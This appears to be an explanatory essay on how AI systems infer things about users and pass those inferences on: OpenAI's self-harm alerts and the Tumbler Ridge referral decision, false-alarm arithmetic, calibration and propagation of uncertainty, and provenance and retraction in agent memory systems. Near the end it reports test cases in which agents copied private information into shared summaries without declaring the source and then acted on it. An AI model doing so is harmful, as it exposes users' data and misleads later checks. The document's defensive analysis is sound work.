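Whether a particular agent can read an assistant's memories depends on how the company has connected them. A buyer can test this by saving a harmless false memory in a dummy account, such as that the user has a bad knee, and then asking the agent to book a hotel. If the agent chooses a ground-floor room, it has read the memory. If it also tells the hotel about the knee, it has shared the memory with a third party.

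### When a conversation suggests danger

Chat services also infer that some users may hurt themselves or other people, and they may report this to somebody outside the conversation.

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering Trusted Contact to adults, extending an alert system for teenagers whose accounts were linked to a parent's (Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults*). A user can nominate one adult, who has to accept. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, when an automated system detects that a user may be talking about self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case and decides whether to send an alert.

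HT World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature* reports that the alert gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and includes no transcript. This process preserves some of the uncertainty about the user's state that a memory entry would lose. The user knows in advance that an alert is possible, a person checks the inference, and the contact receives a reason to get in touch instead of a diagnosis.

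Alerting the police about possible violence is harder, as a case in Canada shows. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it but did not contact the police.

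O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to refer the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack. The company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. It had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing a target, a means and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account.

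News reports can give the impression that OpenAI loosened its criteria because of the shooting, but O'Leary dates that change to "several months ago". What the company promised after the attack was the following:

- to keep revising the criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts
- to set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- to direct distressed users to local support services
- to get better at detecting banned users who return
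- to review periodically the thresholds that its automated systems use for possible violence

The fourth promise responds to a ban that failed to stop the shooter from using ChatGPT. The ban removed the account OpenAI was worried about, but the shooter had opened a second one, which the company discovered only after the police released the shooter's name.

If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack, reviewing recently banned accounts under the new criteria might have led it to report this one in time. The letter does not mention such a review. Any organisation that changes its threshold for serious danger should also apply the new threshold to its old cases.

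British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. The lawsuit alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), citing the Guardian). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It also accuses the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product (TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

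These are allegations, and the conversations that would help test them are not public. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to the province's attorney general, OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government. Without that history, outsiders cannot judge how strong the warning was in June 2025, before anyone knew what would happen.

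### False alarms and missed warnings

People can die when a warning is missed. A false alarm can bring armed police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel, and it can lead people in distress to stop confiding in anyone. Real threats are rare, so most alarms will be false unless the detector is extremely accurate.

In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that 0.15% of its weekly users expressed a risk of self-harm or suicide, according to *ChatGPT Adds ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous*. That is 1,500 in every million. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 1,350 people who had expressed a risk and 9,985 who had not, so only 12% of its flags would be correct. Human reviewers could clear many of the wrong flags by reading the conversations. If the same detector looked for planned attacks, which are far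 rarer, a much smaller share of its flags would be correct.

Even a low chance that a user is planning an attack can justify a report if the harm it might prevent is large enough. Suppose a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, and a report has a one in ten chance of preventing the attack. A correct report then prevents, on average, as much harm as 1,000 unnecessary visits cause, so reporting makes sense if the chance that the user is planning an attack exceeds about 1 in 1,000.

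But that calculation holds only if the police can follow up every report properly. If a low threshold produces more reports than they can handle, each one becomes less likely to prevent anything. If the chance of prevention fell from one in ten to one in a thousand, a correct report would be worth only ten unnecessary visits, and the threshold would rise to about 9%. A company therefore cannot choose a sensible threshold without knowing how many reports the police can handle.

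The threshold should also depend on who receives the report. A worried text from a friend the user chose does much less harm than a police visit, so a service can justify alerting a trusted contact on weaker evidence. Restricting an account can also do harm by cutting a distressed person off from something they rely on, and in the Tumbler Ridge case it did not keep the user off the service.

A company that fails to report a user who later attacks someone may be named in the news. But when the police visit a reported user and no attack follows, often nobody can tell whether the report was a mistake or prevented an attack. Public pressure is therefore likely to push companies to lower their thresholds for reporting users, even if false alarms are doing more harm than anyone has noticed.

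In the letter, O'Leary promises transparency about referrals to law enforcement but does not give the number of referrals or the false-alarm rate. The most useful figures to publish would be how many users the company reports, how many of those reports the police consider credible, and how many people lose their accounts and regain them on appeal.

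## Passing uncertainty to the next system

How much an inference's uncertainty matters depends on the decision it informs. Suppose the insurer whose detector flagged 3,890 of 10,000 claims has to decide whether to investigate the flagged claims. An investigation costs £300, and catching a fraud saves £4,000. Investigating a claim therefore saves money, on average, if the probability of fraud is above 300 / 4,000, or 7.5%.

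Of the 3,890 flagged claims, 280 (7.2%) are fraudulent. Investigating every flagged claim at £300 each would cost £1,167,000. Catching the frauds would save £4,000 each, or £1,120,000 in total, so the insurer would lose £47,000.

A system that treats "stressed" as fact uses 9.5% instead, so it predicts about 370 frauds and a saving of about £1,482,000. After the cost of the investigations, the predicted gain is about £315,000.

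The insurer could discover this mistake without any theory of uncertainty by investigating a random sample of 500 flagged claims. That is about enough to distinguish 7.2% from 9.5%, and it would cost only about £6,000 on average after savings. But the result would apply only to that detector, threshold and group of customers, and many systems act on inferences that nobody can check afterwards. The methods in this table are for those cases, listed roughly from the simplest to the most demanding.

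| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a probability instead of a label | A model that outputs scores and a field that can store them | The next system rounds the score to yes or no, or reads it as the probability of something else |
| Calibrate on the population in use | Recent cases from that population with known answers | The customers, the equipment or the model change |
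| Sum over the possible states | A probability for each state and the outcome rate in each | The outcome rates come from a different group of people |
| Simulate by repeated draws | A working copy of every step | The simulation treats shared errors as independent |
| Correct for known misclassification rates | Sensitivity and specificity in the population in use | The result describes a group, and a weak test makes it unstable |
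| Abstain when doubt is large | A threshold and a fair alternative | Confident mistakes get through, or abstaining delays the person |

### A probability instead of a label

About 65% of the flagged callers are stressed. Suppose the detector can split the flagged callers into two equal groups. Callers in the first group have a 0.9 probability of being stressed, and those in the second have a 0.4 probability. The fraud rate is 9.5% among stressed callers and 2.9% among the rest (200 of 6,850). A caller in the first group therefore has a 0.9 × 9.5% + 0.1 × 2.9% = 8.9% probability of committing fraud, and a caller in the second group has a 5.6% probability.

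If the insurer investigated only the first half, it would gain about £106,000. But the label "stressed" makes the two halves look the same, and investigating both would lose money.

A model that chooses among several states should pass on all their probabilities. Researchers at the UK's national measurement institute recommend this in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025). They compare two outputs whose most likely class has a probability of 0.5. In one, a second class has 0.46. In the other, five others have 0.1 each. If the classes were callers' emotions, the first caller would almost certainly be, say, angry or frightened, while the second could be in any of six states. A system that received only "angry, 0.5" for both callers could not distinguish them.

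Even a full set of probabilities can lose its meaning when one system passes it to another. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, recommend keeping track of what a measure of uncertainty is about, what decision it supports, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. They regard an unflagged change in what the measure is about, or in what it is used for, as the main failure when it passes between components. If the claims system copies a 0.9 for stress into a field called "deception risk", the number is as misleading as the label was. A change of use matters too, because a score reliable enough for deciding which calls to return first may be too unreliable for holding payments.

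### Calibration on the insurer's own callers

Suppose the detector's developer tested it on recordings in which half of the speakers were stressed. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, 80% of the speakers it flagged were stressed, so the developer attaches a probability of 0.8 to every flag. Only 31.5% of the insurer's callers are stressed, so the correct probability for them is 0.65. If the insurer uses 0.8 anyway, it calculates an 8.2% probability of fraud and expects to gain £109,000 by investigating every flagged claim, which reverses its decision, as using the label did.

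Calibration can also deteriorate while the task stays the same. Bilson and colleagues trained a model to recognise forest, cropland, grassland and settlements in satellite images of part of Scotland from June 2020. It misclassified 1.2% of the pixels in other parts of the 2020 images, and 5.7% in images of the same area taken a year later. The researchers also scored the model's probabilities on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than knowing how common each type of land is. That score worsened from 0.08 to 0.57.

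Users can recalibrate a model by grouping past cases by score, measuring how often the model was right at each score, and replacing the score with that frequency. Péron, Calafiura and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN*, did this for a chain of models that reconstructs the paths of particles in a physics experiment. One model's scores were far too low, and the best cut-off rose from 0.01 to almost 0.5 after recalibration. But the share of particles the chain reconstructed rose only from 94.4% to 94.5%, because the team had already chosen cut-offs that suited the uncalibrated scores.

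A badly calibrated score can do little harm when one team tunes the whole chain of systems. It is more dangerous when another team starts using the score and reads 0.01 as a 1% chance.

### Summing over the possible states

The calculation for the 0.9 group works for any number of states:

expected result = p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂ + … + pₖμₖ

Each p is the probability that the person is in a given state, and each μ is the average result for people in that state. The calculation assumes that once the state is known, the flag doesn't help predict the result. This assumption fails if, for example, the detector also reacts to people who read from a prepared script, and fraudsters do this more often. The insurer then needs the fraud rate among flagged callers.

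An average does not show how far individual results may be from it. The law of total variance divides that spread into two parts. If X is the uncertain state and Y is the downstream result, then:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term, the variance of the conditional mean, is the part due to uncertainty about the upstream output. It measures how much the average result differs between the states the person might be in, and it would be zero if the state were known. The second term is the average variance that would remain even then.

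Péron and colleagues reverse these names in their theoretical discussion, calling the first term "intrinsic" to the later model and the second "propagated" from the earlier one. Their experiment still fits the labelling used here, because they measured propagated uncertainty by varying the earlier model's output while holding the later model fixed. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes a similar division for AI agents, between "intrinsic" uncertainty from the current step and "extrinsic" uncertainty from earlier steps. Comparing such figures therefore requires checking the formulas as well as the names.

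Suppose the insurer schedules a follow-up call with each flagged caller. Calls with stressed people last 20 minutes on average and calls with others last 10, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes in both groups. The probability of fraud can be analysed in the same way:

| Result | Variance due to doubt about stress | Variance that would remain | Share due to doubt about stress |
|---|---|---|---|
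| Length of the call | 0.65 × 0.35 × (20 − 10)² = 22.75 | 2² = 4 | 85% |
| Fraud (1 if yes, 0 if no) | 0.65 × 0.35 × (0.095 − 0.029)² = 0.001 | 0.066 | 1.5% |

A scheduling system that treated "stressed" as fact would allow 20 minutes for every call, when the average is 16.5. It would also assume a standard deviation of 2 minutes, when the real one is about 5.

Knowing exactly which callers are stressed would remove almost none of the uncertainty about fraud. It would still be worth money, because the insurer could investigate only the 2,520 stressed callers among those flagged, catch 240 frauds and gain £204,000. The variance shows where the uncertainty comes from, but the value of resolving it depends on whether doing so would move people across the 7.5% threshold.

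### Simulating the whole chain

Real chains contain thresholds, exceptions and several models, so a formula may be impractical. The insurer can instead run the chain many times. In each run, it draws a state for every caller from the model's probabilities, applies the usual rules and records the result. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty in the chain's final output.

Péron and colleagues ran their chain 100 times. Each time, they randomly switched off a tenth of the units in parts of its neural networks to represent uncertainty about the models. About half of the second model's uncertainty came from the first, but the share of particles that the whole chain reconstructed varied by only about 0.05%. An insurer could get a similarly steady total even if different people were wrongly investigated in each run, so it should also record how often each person's result changes.

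Simulations can greatly understate uncertainty if they treat shared errors as independent. Du (2025), in *System-Level Uncertainty Quantification with Multiple Machine Learning Models*, points out that models trained on the same data may make related errors, and sets out a way to simulate them together. A similar problem can arise with a single model. If the insurer simulates each of the 3,890 flagged claims separately, it will find about 280 frauds, and the financial result will have a standard deviation of about £64,000. Now suppose the phone network has changed how it processes sound, and the insurer considers it equally likely that 50% or 80% of flagged callers are now stressed. The average is still 65%, but the number of frauds would be about 242 at 50% and 319 at 80%. The standard deviation rises to about £167,000, because an error that affects every call does not average out.

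Repeated runs can also take a lot of computation. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning-Based Prediction*, Du (2025) fits a polynomial to a limited number of runs and calculates the mean and spread from its coefficients. The coefficients also show how much of the spread comes from each input and how much from the model, so a developer can see what to improve first. However, the number of terms in the polynomial grows quickly with the number of uncertain inputs.

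### Correcting a total for known mistakes

Sometimes a downstream system needs only a total, such as the share of callers who are stressed, to plan staffing. The detector flags 38.9% of callers, including some who are calm, and misses others who are stressed. If its error rates are known, the insurer can work backwards:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

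With the insurer's figures, this gives (0.389 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 31.5%, which is correct. This percentage does not show which callers are stressed, so it cannot justify a label in anyone's file.

The answer also depends on accurate error rates. If the specificity were really 75%, the true share would be 25%. For a weak test, the correction is almost useless. In the Florida experiment, CVSA examiners flagged 64% of lies and 62% of truthful statements. The denominator is the difference between those rates, only 0.02, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate by 50 points.

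### Giving a language model the confidence values

These formulas suit statistical models and written rules. A language model that reads a customer's file receives text, so the simplest way to pass on doubt is to write "stressed (confidence 0.65)" instead of "stressed". In *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (November 2026), Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh tested whether such numbers help. They gave models a list of findings about a picture and asked them to classify the picture, then repeated the test, adding only the source's confidence in each finding.

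The experiment used three sets of pictures:

- **Birds.** People had described a bird's features and marked each description "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The model had to choose among seven, eight or nine species.
- **Scenes.** A vision model had scored how well various descriptions matched each of 80 photographs. The model received the ten best matches and had to choose between a park, office cubicles, a supermarket and a coffee shop.
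- **Skin lesions.** Seven classifiers had looked for warning signs in 395 photographs and reported their confidence. The model had to decide whether each lesion was malignant.

Three text-only models took part, and they never saw the pictures. The table gives the change in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, in percentage points:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B | Qwen3-32B |
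|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | +1.95 to +5.98 | +2.56 to +4.61 | +4.53 to +7.84 |
| Scenes | +5.93 | +6.69 | +26.18 |
| Skin lesions | +2.90 | +0.25 | +9.10 |

Much of the scores' benefit seems to come from helping models discount weak evidence. When the researchers gave the models ten descriptions of a scene instead of the best three, 18 correct answers became wrong without the scores and seven became wrong with them.

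To check whether the models were using the scores properly, Chatterjee and colleagues put the ten descriptions in random order and shuffled the scores among them. The models did 14 to 20 points better with correct scores than with shuffled ones, and 12 to 27 points better than with no scores. This is good evidence that they connected each score with its own description. But two of the three models also did better with shuffled scores than with none, by about 7 and 8 points, so some of the gain may come from seeing any numbers at all, perhaps because they indicate that the descriptions are uncertain.

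The benefit was smaller and less consistent for two models that also received the pictures. On birds, their scores changed by −0.06 to +2.07 points. Both already classified every scene correctly. On skin lesions, one model improved with any number of findings, while the other scored 2.3 points lower with one finding and 1.8 points higher with all seven.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. Chatterjee and colleagues tried three prompts with each text-only model on skin lesions and report that including uncertainty helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt. They counted a combination if it improved with at least one of three ways of expressing uncertainty. Adding confidence values alone helped in six combinations, made no difference in one and made results worse in two.

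Accurate findings also helped more than confidence values did. When the models received the correct answers about all seven warning signs, in the same yes-or-no form, they scored 7 to 14 points higher than with the classifiers' findings and confidence values. An organisation that can improve its upstream model should probably do that first.

All five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models might use confidence values better, or might gain less because they already treat the evidence cautiously. Every task also involved classifying a picture with a known answer, but a claims office has no such answer for a caller's feelings.

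### When to abstain

A downstream system can also leave an inference unused. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even a calibrated risk does not determine the right action. A 65% chance that a caller is stressed is enough reason to ask whether she needs help, because a wrong guess wastes a few seconds, but it is a poor reason to hold her payment.

Xia and colleagues describe systems that stop and ask for help when several next steps seem plausible, or when the information needed for the next step is missing or ambiguous. A claims system could do the same when a recording is too noisy to score. It should abstain more readily when someone can get better information, for example by asking the caller, than when nothing would reduce the doubt.

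The check should come early in the chain. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied false statements that enter the first stage of a chain of language models. GPT-4o detected 72% of them at that stage but only 51% at the fourth. A check at the end of the chain reduced the share that survived only slightly, from 60.7% to 58.4%. In one example, a false cost of $71.2 billion becomes "an 8.3% YoY increase" at the next stage, so a later checker may never see the original figure. Someone who reviews the label "high deception risk" without the stress score also lacks the original figure.

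The final model's own confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) explains that an output can look confident even though it rests on contaminated information from an earlier step. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that, with skin lesions, the model's own uncertainty often increased when upstream confidence values changed a wrong answer to a right one. The upstream values could be a better warning. In the scenes task, a simple statistical model that used only those values ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 80% of the time. But people's "guessing" and "definitely" labels for birds did little better than chance.

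Abstaining can harm people too. If the insurer holds every claim that it cannot score, a caller whose speech has changed after a stroke may wait longer than callers whose claims are scored. An unscored claim should go through the same checks as it would have without the voice model. Michigan treated unanswered questionnaires as suspicious, and no later system should treat a missing score that way. An auditor can check for delays by comparing how long scored and unscored claims take.

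### A probability of what?

The main objection to all these methods is that they can give a precise measure of uncertainty about the wrong thing. If the detector learned from listeners' labels, then even a well-calibrated 0.65 estimates how likely a listener is to call the caller stressed, not how likely the caller was to feel stressed. Passing the number on could even make people trust the result more, because "0.65" looks more scientific than "stressed".

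The insurer can put bounds on the missing part. Let a be the share of people who feel stressed among those whom listeners would label stressed, and b the share among everyone else. For a flagged caller:

probability of feeling stressed = 0.65a + 0.35b

If nobody knows anything about a or b, this could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the probability of fraud could be anywhere from 2.9% to 9.5%. The 7.5% threshold is inside that range, so the score is not enough to decide whether to investigate.

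Now suppose a study asks callers how they felt and estimates that a is between 50% and 85% and b is between 10% and 30%. The probability that a flagged caller feels stressed is then between 36% and 66%, and the probability of fraud is between 5.3% and 7.3%. The whole range for fraud is below 7.5%, so the insurer can decide not to investigate without knowing the exact figures. Xia and colleagues note that some methods already keep a range of probabilities, which preserves distinctions that a single number would lose.

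If a and b are equal, the listeners' label gives no information about the feeling, and the probability of fraud is the same 5% that applies to every claim. Some voice products may be close to this case. In El-Tawil and colleagues' recordings, observers rated how worked up the speakers were, and their ratings showed no agreement with the speakers' own.

Sensitivity analysis asks how far each assumption would have to move to change the decision. This table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were:

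| Assumption | Value used | Investigating all flagged claims pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are fraudulent | 5% | above 5.2% |
| Fraudulent claimants who are stressed | 60% | above 64% |
| Honest claimants who are stressed | 30% | below 27% |
| Specificity of the detector | 80% | above 84% |
| Saving from each fraud caught | £4,000 | above about £4,170 |

No insurer is likely to know what share of fraudsters are stressed to within four percentage points, so the calculation cannot reliably show that investigating loses money. But the insurer has little at stake, since the expected loss is only £12 per claim. The 3,610 honest people it would investigate have more to lose, and the calculation has not yet included their losses. If an investigation costs each of them £10 in time and worry, the total loss rises from £47,000 to about £83,000.

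Even a perfect stress detector can do more harm than good once the cost to honest callers is included. The insurer would gain £255,000 by investigating all 3,150 stressed callers, but 2,850 of them would be honest. If an investigation costs each honest caller more than about £89, their combined costs exceed the insurer's gain.

Bounds and sensitivity analysis work only if someone has measured how listeners' opinions relate to what callers felt, or can at least defend a range for that relationship. They also cover only the assumptions someone has listed. If the insurer cannot defend a range, or if the range leaves the decision open and further research cannot narrow it, the claims system should reject the stress score. It can still use evidence about the claim that does not depend on how the driver felt, such as camera footage of the van.

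## Recording where an inference came from and when it expires

Suppose the insurer decides that the stress score is good enough for one purpose, choosing which callers to offer a call back from a specially trained handler. It still has to store the score in a form that other systems cannot mistake for a fact. At present, the driver's file contains only this:

**Deception risk: high**

A full record of what the voice model inferred would look like this:

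| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | Recording of her claim call, 3 March 2026, four minutes, traffic noise, no earlier recording for comparison |
| Inference | Listeners would probably describe the caller as stressed during this call |
| Model and version | Voice model 4.2, using the definition of "stressed" from January 2026 |
| Time of inference | 3 March 2026, 08:56 |
| Confidence | 0.65 |
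| Calibrated against | Listeners' labels on 2,000 of the insurer's own calls, not callers' reports of how they felt |
| Permitted uses | Offering a call back from a specially trained handler |
| Expiry | 10 March 2026 |
| Her response | Confirmed on 4 March. She needs the car for work and was afraid the insurer would not pay |
| Status | Active |

Deception does not appear in the full record because no step in the chain measured it. Anyone adding it would have to fill in the "calibrated against" line, and the insurer has never tested the model against known lies.

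Here the driver has confirmed and explained the inference. If she had replied that she was calm, the insurer should have stopped using the inference, whatever its confidence value, because under Inoshita's rule her account of how she felt is final.

The record needs the version of the definition as well as the version of the model. If the insurer raises its cut-off, "stressed" means something different in old and new records, even though the model is the same. *MemShift* (2026) notes that three formats for moving AI agents' memories between systems carry provenance but not the version of the definition an inference depended on.

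The insurer should also log every system that reads the record and what that system did next. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace AI agents' work, recommends recording the links from each retrieved memory to the claims, actions and later memories it influenced. If the memory turns out to be wrong, someone can find what it affected without searching the whole history.

### How PROV connects the records

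The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such links in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* defines three basic concepts:

- An **entity** is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. The recording, the stress score and the label are entities.
- An **activity** happens over time and uses or produces entities. Scoring the call is an activity, and so is writing the label.
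- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The voice model, its vendor and the employee who chose the cut-off can all be agents.

A derivation link connects an entity to an earlier one that it came from. In PROV's notation, the links in the driver's case look like this:

```
wasDerivedFrom(stress_score, recording)
wasDerivedFrom(deception_label, stress_score)
wasDerivedFrom(register_entry, deception_label)
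wasDerivedFrom(payment_hold, deception_label)
wasDerivedFrom(renewal_price, deception_label)
```

The links point back in time, which helps anyone who doubts a result trace its origin. In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart about crime. She follows the links from the chart to the regional figures and then to the government's original data, and finds out who compiled the chart.

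To correct an error, the insurer follows the links in the other direction. It looks for everything derived from the label, then everything derived from those results, until it finds nothing more. This way it finds the "suspicion noted" entry in the fraud register, which a search for "deception" would miss. It also avoids changing another customer's "high deception risk" label, which an investigator wrote after finding forged receipts.

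In PROV, "invalidation" is the point at which an entity is no longer available for use, including through expiry. One of W3C's examples is a voucher for a free beer, which may still exist after happy hour but is no longer valid. The driver's stress record can work the same way. After 10 March no system may act on the record, but the insurer can still use it to explain its actions in March.

The standard does not detect derivations, so somebody has to record them. If an employee pastes the label into a spreadsheet without recording a link, a later correction to the label will not reach the spreadsheet.

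Software also cannot assume that if C was derived from B, and B from A, then C was derived from A. Paul Groth explains in his email *Re: prov-o rec confusion* (2013) that W3C's working group could not agree on this rule because it does not obviously hold in some examples. Users who want links that follow the rule can define their own. The insurer needs such links to find affected records, but it should not delete every record it finds. If a flag led an investigator to a forged receipt, the receipt is still forged after the insurer retracts the flag.

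### Retracting the driver's label

In April, camera footage confirms the driver's account, and the insurer retracts the label. It then has to deal with everything derived from it:

| Derived from the label | What the insurer can do | What it cannot easily undo |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud register entry | Retract it and tell every company that read it | Decisions those companies have already made |
| Fraud score | Recalculate it without the label or the register entry | Actions that staff took because of the old score |
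| Payment hold | Pay the claim and compensate her for hiring a car | The weeks of worry and any work she lost |
| Renewal price | Recalculate it and refund the difference | Her decision to leave for a more expensive insurer |
| Summary of her file | Rewrite it from the remaining evidence | What a handler remembers |
| Fraud model trained on past files | Remove the label from the data and retrain | The old model's decisions about other customers |

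If the fraud-scoring system had counted the label and its copy as two separate warnings, her estimated probability of fraud would fall from 10.3% to the 5% that applies to every claim.

Removing the label from the training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. One wrong label among thousands will hardly matter, so the insurer can wait until it next retrains the model. But if the insurer concludes that stress did not justify the label for anyone, it should retrain the fraud model before using it again. It also needs a list of the labels each version learned from, so it can review the people those versions flagged.

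Even a crude note can help with such a review years later, as the Dutch tax office's "MT besluit februari 2016" helped the auditors.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this process for AI agents that share a memory. When someone retracts a belief, MemTX also revokes any beliefs derived from it and sets summaries aside until an agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It logs reversible actions as needing compensation and irreversible ones as "leaked". It treats each type of action as permanently reversible or irreversible, so it cannot represent a refund that staff can cancel today but not tomorrow. *PLACEMEM* (2026) extends corrections to search indexes and to stored computations that an agent would otherwise reuse.

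New evidence may also undermine an inference that nobody has formally retracted. *TRACE* (2026) applies an explicit retraction directly, but when a conflict is only implied, it checks whether the earlier statement could still be current. A shared topic is not enough to establish a conflict. For example, the driver's calm call about her windscreen in September does not prove that she was calm in March.

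Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested whether following the links improves an agent's answers. They wrote 100 cases, each with six memories and one new piece of evidence. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the researchers' system marks the old address as superseded and claims that depend on it as needing verification, but keeps the old text for questions about the past. The system answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the next-best method. A method that rewrote old memories correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past.

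Following the links beyond the first memory made less difference to the answers. Without this step, the system made 11 errors instead of three, a difference that chance could explain. With only six memories per case, the model usually received the new evidence anyway. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links by hand, whereas an insurer with years of unlinked files would have to reconstruct them.

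The system in *Memory Beyond Recall* (Fei, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise keeps an old belief and links it to its replacement in both directions. Removing these links lowered its score on a test of personalised answers by about 2.9 percentage points. The system also infers users' "latent intentions", meaning concerns about possible future events, and links each one to the facts behind it. These links let a reviewer see why the system inferred a concern, but they do not show that the user has it.

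### Storing a probability or a status

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, start with an agent that gets no reply from an online service. If it saves "the service failed", it may avoid the service and never discover that the problem was temporary. Their system, BeliefMem, saves both explanations, each with its own probability. When new evidence supports one of them, the system raises its probability:

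new probability = 1 − (1 − old probability) × (1 − strength of the evidence)

The result cannot exceed 0.99. If the evidence supports a rival explanation, the probability drops to 0.25 and the system archives the previous value.

An assistant with this design could store "afraid of being caught lying" and "afraid of not being believed" side by side, which is better than saving only the first. But the probabilities need caution, because Liao and colleagues state that they are a language model's confidence scores and are not calibrated. Every new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9, so the system would record 0.7 for a guess that the model rated at 0.3.

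The formula also counts repeated evidence as new. With a strength of 0.5, one further observation raises 0.7 to 0.85, and five raise it to the 0.99 limit, even if all five are copies of the same phone call. By contrast, one observation in favour of a rival, however weak, cuts 0.99 to 0.25.

The table compares BeliefMem with two simplified versions of it. The first test consists of questions about long conversations, and the second consists of household tasks for an agent in a text-based simulation.

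| Version | Conversations (F1, out of 100) | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the likeliest conclusion | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| Keeps rival conclusions but hides their probabilities | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| Keeps rival conclusions and shows their probabilities | 42.4 | 59.9% |

In the household tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the alternatives. The conversation scores probably overstate the benefit of the whole design, because Mem0, an existing system that stores single conclusions, scored 35.2 in the same researchers' test but 41.0 in its developers' test. In another experiment, Liao and colleagues planted 102 wrong memories and then supplied a mixture of accurate and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of them as a system that stored one conclusion at a time.

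*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses words instead of probabilities. One language model reads a user's history and writes records that each contain a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The scope might limit a request for oat milk to a single delivery. The status is active, superseded or retracted, where "retracted" means the user has asked the assistant to stop using the information. A second model uses the records to help the user.

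The researchers tested whether the second model used these fields, with ten multiple-choice questions per condition. HabitusMem's writer had marked the retraction in all ten relevant memories. Even so, of the two answering models, Qwen answered only one of the ten questions correctly and DeepSeek answered two.

| What the record contained | Qwen | DeepSeek | Qwen, without the extra fields |
|---|---|---|---|
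| A retracted preference | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A preference that a newer one had replaced | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| A preference that applied only with a partner, when the user was alone | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The exact rates are uncertain because each row rests on ten invented questions, and stronger models may do better. On a benchmark of 5,000 questions, the extra fields improved accuracy by only 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points.

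For the driver's record, BeliefMem's rival conclusions are better for an emotion with several possible causes, while HabitusMem's scope and status are better for limiting what an assistant does with the inference. Both rely on the model reading the memory to act on the doubt or the restriction, and the retraction test shows that a model can fail badly at this.

### Rules that block a use

The insurer therefore needs to enforce its restrictions in software that the downstream system cannot override. Its payment engine could accept only fields marked as documented, measured or stated by the customer, and reject any marked as inferred. It should also reject unmarked fields. Otherwise the engine would accept "Deception risk: high", which has no recorded source, but reject the careful record because it is marked as inferred.

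Each system that wants the driver's stress record would have to state its purpose, and an access rule would check the purpose, status and expiry date:

- On 4 March the call-back system requests the record and receives it.
- On the same day the payment engine requests it and receives nothing.
- On 11 March the call-back system requests it again and receives nothing.

A label lets a handler use judgement, but it works only if each reader notices and follows it. A rule works even if nobody is paying attention, but it is less flexible, so somebody needs the authority to approve exceptions and should record the reason for each one. The rule still depends on accurate labels, because it checks the purpose, status and date they record.

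Li and colleagues tested a rule of this kind with MemTX, a method that keeps a new memory as a draft until it passes several checks. MemTX blocks irreversible actions while any new draft is unresolved, even an unrelated one. In 24 simulated refund cases, tested with five language models, it was the only one of nine methods that never caused an irreversible action based on a wrong value. A method that checked for contradictions only when saving a memory caused such actions in 25% to 50% of cases. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, MemTX did about as well as its closest rival in the main test of 90 tasks, but the rival caused such actions in 25% of the refund cases.

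Even the stricter version of MemTX's block requires only that the memory contain at least one belief that passed every check. It does not check whether the information behind a particular action is sound. A payment engine that examines each of its own inputs would be safer.

The most serious failure came when an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring the source, and then acted on the summary. All nine methods failed every such case with every model. An insurer would have the same problem if a language model read the stress score and wrote "caller seemed anxious and may be hiding something" in the notes.

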